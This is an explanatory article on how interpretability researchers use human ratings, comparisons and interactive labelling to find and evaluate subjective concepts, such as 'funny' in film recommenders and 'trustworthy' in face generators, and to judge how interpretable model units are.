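# Measuring subjective concepts in AI models with human judgement

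## What is measured when people judge a model's concepts

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained AI models in terms that people understand. Much of this work involves searching for concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise across many inputs, such as stripes in photographs, legal language in documents or humour in films. Some concepts have a test that settles every case. For example, anyone can look up the year a film came out. There is no such test for "funny", "violent" or "healthy food", so a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned one of these concepts has to ask people.

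People also have to judge whether a part of a model is understandable, because a thing can only be understandable to someone. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that attempts to find necessary and sufficient conditions for everyday categories have repeatedly failed. They settle for a pragmatic approach, showing people the material and using the recorded judgements as the measure of interpretability.

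### Where "funny" could sit in a film recommender

A common kind of recommender learns only from ratings. It gives every user and every film a list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, trained such a system on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films, with fifty numbers per film. The system received no labels marking which films are funny, but if a taste for funny films affects how people rate, a film's fifty numbers may still reflect how funny it is.

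Each of those numbers is an activation, the value that one unit of the model takes for a given input. A unit is any single internal quantity, such as a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons in an image model that respond to the same pattern in different places), or one of the latents described below. A direction is a weighted mixture of units. Suppose each film had only three numbers, and the direction for "funny" had the weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8. A film with the activations 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5 would score 0.88 along it, and a film with 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 would score 0.22, so the first would count as funnier. A single neuron is also a direction, with all the weight on one unit. A direction fitted to labelled examples of a concept is called a concept activation vector, or CAV.

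Single neurons often look like poor candidates for concepts, because one neuron may respond to cars and also to cats. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular remedy. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active latents out of many, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, put one inside a recommender and trained it to minimise

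‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where y is the original list of activations, ŷ the rebuilt list, z the list of latents and λ a constant. The first term keeps the copy faithful. The second adds up the sizes of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

Latents have no names when training ends. To name one, a researcher usually collects its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly, and writes a description, a word or sentence stating what it responds to. Language models now do much of the writing. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, trained SAEs with 22 latents on two MovieLens recommenders and gave each latent's top films to GPT-4.5, which wrote a short label whenever it found a common theme. In each recommender, one latent was labelled "Comedy". They checked the labels against MovieLens's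 genre records. In the simpler recommender, all of the comedy latent's top fifty films were listed as comedies. In the other, which feeds the numbers through a small neural network, 90% of the top ten and 66% of the top fifty were. Top-activating examples show only a unit's highest activations, and a description that fits those can fit its lower activations much less well.

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are needed for this. Cammarata attributes the tangled neurons of one much-studied early image model mostly to its architecture and to weak tools, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron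 Basis*. The outcome matters less for collecting human judgements, because a rater (a person who supplies judgements in a study) can look at top-activating examples of either kind of unit.

Another difficulty is that most descriptions of neurons and latents cover what activates them, which may differ from what they then do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that adds the word "John" to the output in two unrelated settings, one where the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one where it concerns the Gospel writer. The automatic description of when that neuron activates does not mention John. A rater who compared the description with the activating inputs might well approve it without learning that the neuron adds "John" to the output.

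### Two questions for raters

Researchers put two different questions to people, and the answers measure different things.

One kind of question is about the input, such as whether a film is funny or which of two films is funnier. Raters can answer it without knowing anything about the model. With enough answers, a researcher can try to locate the concept by looking for a direction along which the films that people call funny score high. Disagreement among raters is a finding about the concept "funny" rather than about the model.

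The other is about the model. People judge whether these films have something in common and whether "slapstick comedy" describes it. Their answers give a score for a unit or a description, and averaging over many units gives a score for the whole model or for the method that wrote the descriptions. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of this second kind, crowd workers judged descriptions from five methods for explaining neurons in image models, and a method called Linear Explanations won by a sizeable lead. The result helps someone choose a method, but the study wasn't meant to locate a particular concept.

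A bad score on the second question is harder to interpret than disagreement on the first, because the latent may mix unrelated films, the description may be clumsy, or the rater may not know the films. But some versions of the second question have a right answer, unlike the question of whether a film is funny. If a rater has to say which of two new films activates a latent more strongly, their answer can be checked against the model's activations, however subjective "funny" may be.

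### Why a dictionary or a dataset does not settle "funny"

A concept is subjective when competent people can disagree on it without either being mistaken. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) defines a similar idea, the soft attribute, as a property that is not a verifiable fact everyone could agree on, but that one item can still meaningfully have more of than another. People may rank films the same way and differ only on where "funny" begins (degree subjectivity), or they may mean different things by the word (sense subjectivity). Göpfert and colleagues give the example of one user who means slapstick by "funny" and another who means dry political satire. These two users will rank the same films quite differently.

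A dictionary is no help here. "Causing amusement" covers slapstick and satire equally, and leaves open who has to be amused, and how much.

A labelled dataset records how people have used a word. In MovieLens, for example, users attach tags to films, and "funny" is a common one. A tag is either present or absent, so it cannot rank two films that both have it. If the tag is absent, viewers may have found the film unfunny, or they may not have thought of the word. Balog and colleagues add that popular films have more chances to collect tags, and that tagging sites often show users earlier labels, which encourages them to use the same words. They took 60 soft attributes from real conversations about films and found only 47% of them in the standard MovieLens tag collection.

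The researchers collected their own judgements. Each crowd worker first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each attribute, the worker then got one of those films as an anchor and sorted about ten others into "less", "about the same" and "more". Agreement on "funny" was 0.949, close to "scary" and "gory" at the top of the list, which surprised the researchers. By their formula, two raters who picked directions at random would average about 0.75. Göpfert and colleagues, working from MovieLens tags, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, placing "funny" among the most subjective of 13 tags. They tested how well directions in the recommender's space could predict people's tagging. Accuracy for "funny" ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 depending on the method, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 for "sci-fi".

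Both results can be true because they measure different things. Balog and colleagues compared people with people, on well-known films that the raters had seen. Göpfert and colleagues compared people's tags with a model's numbers, and had to count a film as not funny for a user who had given it only other tags. They note that a poor fit can also mean that the model never learned a good representation of the concept. A researcher would probably give up on "funny" after seeing only the tags, but might consider it nearly objective after seeing only the comparisons.

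### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements agree, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is how well a score measures what researchers say it measures. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) makes the same distinction between an instrument that measures a well-defined property and one that only gives repeatable outputs.

Raters can be perfectly reliable without measuring the concept they were asked about. Suppose a researcher shows two raters the posters of ten films they have never seen and asks which films are funny. Both raters pick the five whose posters have bright colours and grinning actors, and they pick the same five again a month later. People who have watched all ten films find two of those five funny, and three of the other five. The raters' judgements match the viewers' on only four films out of ten, which is worse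 than chance, because the raters were consistently responding to poster design. Balog and colleagues also showed their workers posters and titles, but only for films each worker had seen. That restriction is important because it let the workers judge the films from memory instead of guessing from the posters.

Adding more raters would not fix the problem with the poster study. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, separates random measurement errors from systematic ones. Random errors tend to cancel out as more judgements are averaged, but a systematic error remains however many there are. Inconsistent answers are also a problem, because a question so vague that people answer it differently every time can hardly measure anything. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats consistent scoring and validity as separate conditions, both necessary.

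The comedy latent in the simpler recommender is a real but milder example. Anyone who checks its top fifty films against the genre records again will get the same 100%. This is a sound measure of how well the latent matches a genre label, but a shaky measure of "funny", because a comedy that nobody laughed at counts in the latent's favour and a witty thriller counts against it.

One way to test validity is to check whether measures meant to capture the same thing correlate. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) did this for SAEs trained on image models. The standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with a caption-based score that, according to a user study in the same paper, captures how good people find the explanations. The standard metrics therefore cannot all be measuring interpretability.

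Raters may understand the same subjective concept differently. If half of them take "funny" to mean slapstick and half take it to mean satire, the group will look unreliable even if each rater answers consistently. The mistake is then to assume that one list of scores can represent both interpretations.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

In 2017 researchers had no shared way to evaluate interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) noted that most evaluation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed dividing evaluation into three kinds, and the field still uses that division.

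Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on a real task. Spišák and colleagues imagine labelled latents as controls that let a viewer turn up "love story" for a date night, or an editor turn up "David Lynch" for a themed selection. To evaluate a "funny" control this way, researchers would give it to such an editor and check whether the selection improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim want human-written explanations as a baseline for measuring how much the machine-made ones add. Application-grounded studies give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language models, found them rare for that reason.

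In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation, or find the intruder, the item that does not belong with the others. Forced-choice experiments on units and ratings of whether a description fits are also human-grounded. Lay people can do such tasks, which makes large samples affordable. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that it is an open problem which features of the real task the simple one has to keep. For example, someone might guess correctly which film activates the comedy latent and still find a "funny" control useless. Tests of whether people can use a model's concepts are human-grounded only if the participants do a stand-in task rather than their own work.

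The scheme does not cover the first of the two questions, whether a film is funny. People who label or compare films, or who work out a concept together with a system, are supplying the concept that someone may later evaluate rather than evaluating an explanation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for interpretability instead of people. The check against genre records is one such proxy. Klindt and colleagues use another, the average similarity of a unit's top five images, which a separate image network computes. A machine judge, meaning a model that does the rater's task in place of a person, is also a proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model in question, but they also allow them when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity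 measure against choices that participants had made in an earlier experiment, which cost $12,000.

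## Fitting a concept to people's labels and comparisons

The usual way to turn people's examples into a direction is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and tried on image classifiers. Their main example was "striped", a word that people apply in much the same way. The method needs some changes to handle words whose use varies from person to person.

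### From examples to a direction

An analyst who wants to find the concept "striped" in a network first collects photos of striped things as positive examples and random photos as negative ones. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues ran experiments with 30 images from a search engine.

The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each photo. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped photos from the random ones with a flat boundary. With two numbers per photo, the boundary would be a line. The CAV is the boundary's normal vector, which is at a right angle to the boundary and points towards the striped side. The classifier rarely separates the two sets perfectly, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put its usual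 accuracy at 80–95%.

A CAV picks up whatever the positive examples have in common, including features the analyst didn't intend. Kim and colleagues trained one on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties. Sorting pictures this way is an easy way to check a CAV before relying on it. With a subjective concept, the examples also reflect the taste of whoever chose them, which may change while that person is still labelling.

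### Whether a prediction depends on the concept

A network can represent stripes without using them to recognise zebras. To test for use, Kim and colleagues measured how the zebra score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. Write f(x) for the activations that photo x produces at the chosen layer, h for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and v for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The photo's sensitivity to the concept is

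S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two units, the gradient for some photo is (2, −1), and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is their dot product, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score.

The TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photos with a sensitivity above zero. If 90 out of 100 photos do, the score is 0.9. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept with tiny effects can score as high as one with large effects.

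Any set of photos, even a random one, yields a CAV, so a high score from a single CAV proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with new random negatives each time. A meaningless direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, which gives an average of 0.5. They compared their results with 0.5 using a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, and reported only the concepts that passed.

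The test can mislead if an analyst reuses the same 30 unrelated photos as positives in all 500 runs. Those photos will differ from the average photo in some accidental way, and every run will find roughly that difference, so the scores may be consistently above or below 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues describe a test that is more likely to catch this, which compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 can be statistically significant, so analysts should also consider how far the average is from 0.5.

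Random negatives also work badly for telling similar concepts apart. For instance, CAVs for brown hair and black hair tend to point in similar directions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* solves this with relative CAVs, which use examples of one concept as the negatives for the other.

### When people draw the line in different places

Göpfert and colleagues applied CAVs to film recommenders. They did not use the TCAV score, noting that the effect of a film's violence on its predicted rating varies between users.

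For each user who has ever applied the tag "funny", the films with that tag are the positive examples and the user's other tagged films are the negatives. The simplest fit pools everybody's labels. With x for a film's list of numbers, v for the CAV, v·x for the film's score along it, and y = +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, it minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y v·x)) + (λ/2)‖v‖²

The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when films with positive labels score high along v and films with negative labels score low. The second term penalizes large weights, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

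Pooling treats every disagreement between users as noise. The alternative, a method called RankNet, compares films only within one user's labels. If a user tagged film i as funny and left the tag off film j, then i should score higher than j, wherever that user draws the line:

Σᵤ Σᵢⱼ log(1 + exp(−v·(xᵢ − xⱼ))) + (λ/2)‖v‖²

For each user u, i runs over the films with the tag and j over the negatives. (The published formula has i and j swapped, which would reward the wrong order.)

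Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, have seen the same four films. They agree that A is the funniest, followed by B, C and D, and the films' scores along a CAV follow the same order. Ana applies the word "funny" more strictly than Ben does.

| Film | Score along the CAV | Ana's tag | Ben's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | funny | funny |
| B | 0.6 | – | funny |
| C | 0.4 | – | funny |
| D | 0.1 | – | – |

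In the pooled data, B and C each have one positive and one negative label, so no single cut-off can match more than six of the eight labels. Ana's labels place A above B, C and D, while Ben's place A, B and C above D. These six comparisons do not conflict, and the CAV gets all of them right.

Pooling labels does more harm when people have watched different films. Suppose Ana has seen only A and B and labels only A funny, while Ben has seen only C and D and labels only C funny. The pooled labels push the direction towards ranking C above B, although both people would rank B above C. Comparing films only within each person's labels leaves A over B and C over D, which are both correct.

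Once the direction is fixed, each user gets a personal threshold, the cut-off τ that minimises that user's misclassified films:

(number of tagged films with v·x < τ) + (number of negatives with v·x ≥ τ)

(The published version has these inequalities reversed, although the text describes the threshold correctly.) If several thresholds do equally well, Göpfert and colleagues prefer the one with the most room on either side. This gives 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben, which fit both sets of tags perfectly. Real users tag so few films that their thresholds are noisy. A system could ask a few well-chosen questions, such as whether the user considers a certain film violent, but the researchers left that for future work.

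It is unclear how much the different thresholds matter in practice. On MovieLens, RankNet's accuracy was 0.803 and the pooled fit's was 0.727, but these numbers aren't directly comparable because the first is the share of pairs ordered correctly and the second is the share of labels classified correctly. Simulated data allow a fairer comparison because the true order of the items is known. When all simulated users shared one threshold, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.569 for the pooled fit and 0.674 for RankNet. When their thresholds varied, the correlations were 0.566 and 0.671. RankNet's lead was 0.105 both times, so something other than varying thresholds must explain it. In two further simulations, where users could prefer a medium amount of an attribute, the lead grew from about 0.11 to 0.13 or 0.14 when thresholds varied.

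### When people mean different things

Comparing films within each user's labels does not help if users mean different things by the same label. Suppose A and B are slapstick comedies and C and D are satires. Ana tags A and B as funny, and Ben tags C and D. Ana's tags rank A and B above C and D, which makes four comparisons, and Ben's tags reverse all four. Any direction that gives the four films different scores gets exactly four of the eight comparisons right, which is no better than chance.

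Göpfert and colleagues deal with this by giving a tag several CAVs, one for each sense, and assigning every user to one of them. They start from some division of the users into groups and alternate between two steps:

1. Fit a separate CAV vₖ to the comparisons from each group k.
2. Move each user to the group whose CAV puts the most of that user's pairs in the right order, meaning the k with the largest number of pairs for which vₖ·xᵢ ≥ vₖ·xⱼ.

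The process stops when the groups no longer change or the fit hardly improves. In the experiments, this took at most five rounds. The number of senses starts at one and increases until adding another brings little benefit. Ana and Ben would end up in separate groups, and all eight comparisons would fit.

But adding more groups nearly always improves the fit. If Ben had chosen C and D by tossing a coin, a second CAV would have fitted his tags just as well. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that extra senses often improve accuracy through overfitting, even when a tag has only one meaning.

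To test whether the procedure could recover known senses, they merged the MovieLens tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into an artificial tag "funny" and gave each user just one of the three as its meaning. They built "monsters", "intrigue" and "relationship" the same way, and made single-meaning tags from four genres. As a control, they added "odd year", which depends only on whether a film's release year is odd or even. That presumably has nothing to do with taste, so a recommender that learned only from ratings should contain no direction for it. The table gives RankNet's accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order.

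| Artificial tag | One sense | Several senses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd year | 0.505 | 0.593 | 0.088 |
| Comedy | 0.620 | 0.676 | 0.056 |
| Horror | 0.790 | 0.833 | 0.043 |
| Fantasy | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.046 |
| Romance | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.019 |
| Funny (merged) | 0.705 | 0.874 | 0.169 |
| Monsters (merged) | 0.718 | 0.892 | 0.174 |
| Intrigue (merged) | 0.660 | 0.834 | 0.174 |
| Relationship (merged) | 0.634 | 0.840 | 0.206 |

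The "odd year" control scored almost exactly at chance with one sense, as intended, but reached 0.593 with several. The researchers describe this as barely above random, but the gain from the extra senses is larger than that of any genre and about half that of the merged tags. This may be because they held out pairs of users and films rather than whole films, so the same popular film can appear in both training and test data. The extra directions may then help the model memorise which films came out in odd years.

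The merged tags gained about twice as much as the control, which is decent evidence that the procedure finds separate senses when they exist. For an ordinary tag, a gain of less than 0.09 would be weak evidence of more than one sense.

### Testing the senses on raters' comparisons

For a test on explicit comparisons, Göpfert and colleagues turned to SoftAttributes, the dataset from Balog and colleagues' sorting task. It contains about 250,000 pairwise comparisons from 100 raters on 60 attributes. Two films are two steps apart if a rater put one under "more" and the other under "less", and one step apart if one of them was "about the same" as the anchor. The score is a form of rank correlation, an extended Goodman–Kruskal gamma:

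G′ = [Nₛ − N_d + 2(Nₛₛ − N_dd)] / [Nₛ + N_d + 2(Nₛₛ + N_dd)]

Here Nₛ and N_d count the one-step pairs on which the CAV agrees and disagrees with the rater, and Nₛₛ and N_dd do the same for two-step pairs. G′ runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the CAV agrees with the rater on 75% of the pairs, with two-step pairs counting double.

The researchers tested two sets of CAVs, one trained on MovieLens tags, which cover 36 of the 60 attributes well enough, and the other on the raters' own comparisons.

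| RankNet CAVs trained on | Attributes | One sense | Several senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens tags | 36 | 0.199 (60% of pairs) | 0.388 (69%) |
| Raters' comparisons | 60 | 0.523 (76%) | 0.667 (83%) |

Even after allowing for the different sets of attributes, comparisons seem to be much better training data than tags. With one sense, the pooled fit to tags scored 0.226, slightly above RankNet, so correcting for people's different thresholds did not produce a better direction here.

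Göpfert and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that sense subjectivity is a major factor in the raters' judgements. The evidence is weaker than it looks. The raters had not supplied the MovieLens tags, so in the tag-trained test the researchers had to decide which sense each rater held. They chose the sense that best explained the rater's comparisons, then scored the CAVs on those same comparisons. The best of several directions chosen this way will score higher than the average one even when they differ only by chance.

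A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. A random ranking of eleven films has an average correlation of zero with a rater's ranking, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The better of two random rankings averages 0.13, and the best of four 0.24. The tag-trained CAVs had 2.4 senses per attribute on average and gained 0.189, while the rater-trained ones had 4.2 and gained 0.144. The real directions were not random and probably resembled one another, which would make the effect smaller. Still, picking the best direction afterwards could account for a good part of these gains.

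For the rater-trained test, the researchers divided the 100 raters into five groups of 20, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and averaged the results over five rounds. Each held-out rater also had to be assigned a sense, and the paper doesn't explain how. If the researchers again used the raters' test comparisons to choose it, the rise from 0.523 to 0.667 has the same flaw. They could have ruled this out by using half of each held-out rater's comparisons to choose a sense and the other half to score it.

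The number of senses is also suspicious, because all 60 attributes averaged at least 2.5 senses over the five rounds. They include "animated", which hardly has that many meanings when applied to films, and "funny", on which Balog and colleagues found strong agreement in the same data. An average of 4.2 senses also leaves only about 19 training raters per sense. Until someone repeats the test with a clean assignment, 0.523 is the safer figure for CAVs trained on raters' comparisons.

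Göpfert and colleagues also tested the directions in a simulated recommender. When a user asks for something "less violent", the system subtracts a multiple of the CAV from that user's list of numbers and recommends again. The recommendations improved, but in the MovieLens version each simulated user understood a tag exactly as the system's CAV defined it, so the test could not detect a mismatch between the CAV and what people mean by the word.

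### Absolute ratings of faces

Raters can give each item a number instead of comparing items. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, using first impressions of faces, such as how trustworthy or smart someone looks. The ratings record stereotypes that raters share, and the researchers stress that these stereotypes need not match anyone's real character.

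The faces came from StyleGAN2, an image generator that represents each face as a list of 512 numbers. The researchers selected 1,004 realistic faces and recruited 4,157 people online. In each session, a participant rated 100 faces on a single attribute, using a slider that ran, for example, from "not trustworthy" to "trustworthy", and then rated 20 of them again to check consistency. Nobody received a definition of the attribute. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes, for a total of 1,020,000 ratings.

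For each attribute, the researchers averaged the ratings of every face and fitted a linear regression:

mean rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

where z₁ to z₅₁₂ are the generator's numbers for that face. The weights w₁ to w₅₁₂ form a direction that plays the same role as a CAV. Every face has a rating, so the method needs no negative examples.

They measured the fit on faces they had left out of the regression. For most attributes, the direction explained between 50% and almost 80% of the variation in mean ratings. The fit was worse for "typical", "familiar" and "gay". Disagreement among raters limits how well any direction can fit, and "familiar" was close to its limit. The researchers think "familiar" fits poorly because familiarity depends heavily on whom each rater has met, and an average keeps only what raters have in common. The fit for "Black" was further below its limit, possibly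 because the generator had produced too few Black faces. Comparing a score with its limit therefore helps to show whether a poor fit comes from the raters or the model.

Predictions for almost every attribute kept improving as the number of faces rose towards 1,000, although "feminine/masculine" needed fewer faces.

With an image generator, unlike a film recommender, researchers can also test a direction by using it to alter images. They can add a multiple of the "trustworthy" direction to a face's 512 numbers, have the generator draw the altered face, and ask new people whether it looks more trustworthy. Peterson and colleagues ran 20 such experiments with 1,000 new participants, covering ten attributes on both artificial faces and real photographs. They shifted each face half a standard deviation up or down. Ratings rose with the shift in 19 of the 20 experiments; the exception was "familiar"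 on real photographs. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the direction had to change what people saw.

*Capturing variability in children's faces* (2025) provides an outside check by comparing the model's predictions with new ratings of 500 children's faces. The correlations were 0.61 for happiness, 0.61 for gender and 0.78 for "White", but only 0.32 for age, probably because all the faces were young and the model covers the whole lifespan. These attributes are fairly visible, so the check doesn't show how well predictions of "trustworthy" would carry over.

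A direction fitted to mean ratings can predict the means well and still match few individual raters' judgements. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people judged the same faces more than once, which allows stable personal differences to be separated from noise. For trustworthiness, the faces explain less than 10% of the meaningful variation in judgements. The rest depends on the rater. Some people rate all faces higher, which resembles degree subjectivity, and people also order the faces differently, which resembles sense subjectivity. For age and masculinity, the part that raters share is larger than the personal part.

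The evidence for personal meanings is stronger in the face data than in the film data. Todorov and colleagues report that a model of one participant predicted that participant's trustworthiness judgements of new faces better than models of other participants did. For masculinity, it made no difference whose model they used. Each model was matched to its participant before the new faces were shown, so the researchers could not have improved the result by picking the best model afterwards.

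### How stable the directions are

The CAV changes if an analyst draws a new batch of random negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept and model may give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept supports the class, while 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect.

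Under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV provably shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. Experiments with 10 to 300 negatives confirmed this pattern on models for images, text, tables, and images paired with text.

The TCAV score often doesn't settle in the same way. It counts the photos with a positive sensitivity, and some photos have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, however many negatives were used to fit the CAV. Averaging the scores from several independent runs helps, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

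For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using as many negatives as possible in one run. They also recommend computing the CAV as a difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. This is about 46 times faster than fitting a logistic regression and at least comparably stable for the same computing budget. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend spreading the negatives over several smaller runs and averaging the results.

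But their analysis keeps the positive examples fixed. For "funny", a different person's list of funny films might change the direction more than any new batch of negatives, and adding negatives would not reveal this. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs trained for the same concept on different example sets had little similarity. Raters' comparisons and absolute ratings avoid the problem of random negatives but still depend on who the raters are.

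The choice of layer is another source of inconsistency. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs for the same concept consistent if adding them at their respective layers has the same effect on the network. Write a₁ and a₂ for an input's activations at an earlier and a later layer, and f for the processing in between. The condition is

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every input

They found that CAVs from different layers do not meet it. A TCAV score therefore describes one layer rather than the whole model, and they recommend computing CAVs at several layers. Göpfert and colleagues also extracted CAVs from the hidden layers of neural-network recommenders, but they reported results only from the best layers, so readers cannot tell how much the choice of layer mattered.

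A CAV may also be entangled with a second concept. One trained on "striped" might also score red things higher, and the analyst would then mistake some of the model's sensitivity to red for sensitivity to stripes. In a case study on skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues found that entangled concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret, and that using different negatives could substantially change what a CAV meant. They advise checking whether related concepts overlap as expected and whether the CAV depends on where in the image the concept appears, since a CAV can end up representing "stripes on the left".

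Judgements of faces overlap in a similar way. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, found that models trained to predict how happy a face looks also predicted how sociable it looks. Peterson and colleagues offer a way to separate two such directions. To change how smart a face looks without changing how trustworthy it looks, they take the "smart" direction s and remove the part that lies along the "trustworthy" direction t:

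s − t (s·t) / ‖t‖²

Removing one concept from another is harder to justify when the overlap may be part of what people mean. People don't think of red as part of being striped, so an analyst can remove "red" from "striped" without losing anything. But Todorov and colleagues report that faces look more trustworthy as they come closer to happy expressions, even when raters saw only neutral faces. Removing "happy" from "trustworthy" would give a cleaner direction, but it might no longer match what the raters were judging.

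## Interactive sessions in which a person works out a concept

A labelling task assumes that people already know what they mean by a word, but often they have only a rough idea. Someone sorting photos for "healthy food" might easily accept a green salad and reject a doughnut, then come across a salad covered in mayonnaise. They have to decide whether dressing matters. If it does, they may have to reject some of the salads they accepted earlier.

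Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this change concept evolution and warn that it leads to inconsistent labels. *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of someone building a classifier for web pages about gardening, who at first includes the pages of botanical gardens and later decides they don't belong. Fitting a CAV to all of those labels would assume that the concept had stayed the same.

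Writing the definition first doesn't solve the problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed that people needed criteria to grade the outputs of language models, but also had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. An alternative is to let people label examples, look at hard cases and revise the definition in one session.

### From the user's labels to a machine's labels

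Researchers at Google have built three systems that turn one person's idea of a concept into an image classifier. In the first, *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), the user does all the labelling. The user types the concept's name, such as "gourmet tuna", with some phrases that fit it ("seared tuna") and some that don't ("canned tuna"). The system finds matching photos with CLIP or ALIGN, models that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a photo of seared tuna are close to those for the words "seared tuna". The user marks 100 photos as positive or negative, at about 1.7 seconds each, and the system trains a small neural network on the photos' numbers.

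The next step is active learning, in which the program chooses the photos that the person labels. It runs the new classifier on 10 million unlabelled photos and picks those with the smallest gap between the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". For example, it would choose a photo with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 over one with 0.9 and 0.1. The person labels another 100 photos, the program retrains the classifier, and the cycle runs five times. The whole process takes 600 labels and 24 minutes on average.

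Fourteen volunteers each built one classifier and could interpret their concept as they liked. The volunteer whose concept was "stop sign" accepted only real signs in traffic and rejected drawings and posters.

*Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) automates most of the labelling. A language model breaks the user's description into simple questions, such as whether the picture shows food and whether the food is tuna steak. For each photo, one vision model answers the questions and another writes a caption. The language model uses the answers and the caption to decide whether the photo fits the concept. The user labels only 100 photos, which the system uses to choose among six versions of this procedure. The system then labels thousands of other photos and trains a small classifier on those labels.

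The table compares classifiers trained on different labels. Each score measures how well a classifier agrees with the user's own labels on test photos. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it is 1 if the classifier ranks every positive photo above every negative one. Precision is the share of accepted photos that the user labelled positive, and recall is the share of the user's positive photos that the classifier accepts.

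| Source of the training labels | Photos per concept | Seven easy concepts | Seven hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | about 600 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Crowd workers | about 600 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crowd workers | about 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Modeling Collaborator | about 3,000 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The crowd workers had instructions and examples from the user, and three of them voted on each photo. Using five times as many crowd labels improved the classifiers for easy concepts but made those for hard concepts slightly worse. This would be expected if the crowd understood the hard concepts differently from the user, because the extra labels would then fit the classifiers more closely to the crowd's version. For "healthy dish", for example, the classifier trained on the user's labels scored 0.59, while those trained on the two sets of crowd labels scored 0.49 and 0.47.

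"Hard" is only a rough stand-in for "subjective". Stretcu and colleagues called a concept hard if CLIP recognised it poorly from its name alone. The hard group includes "astronaut" and "hand pointing", which most people would apply in much the same way, while "arts and crafts" counted as the easiest concept. Each concept also had only one user, so an unusual volunteer could strongly affect the result.

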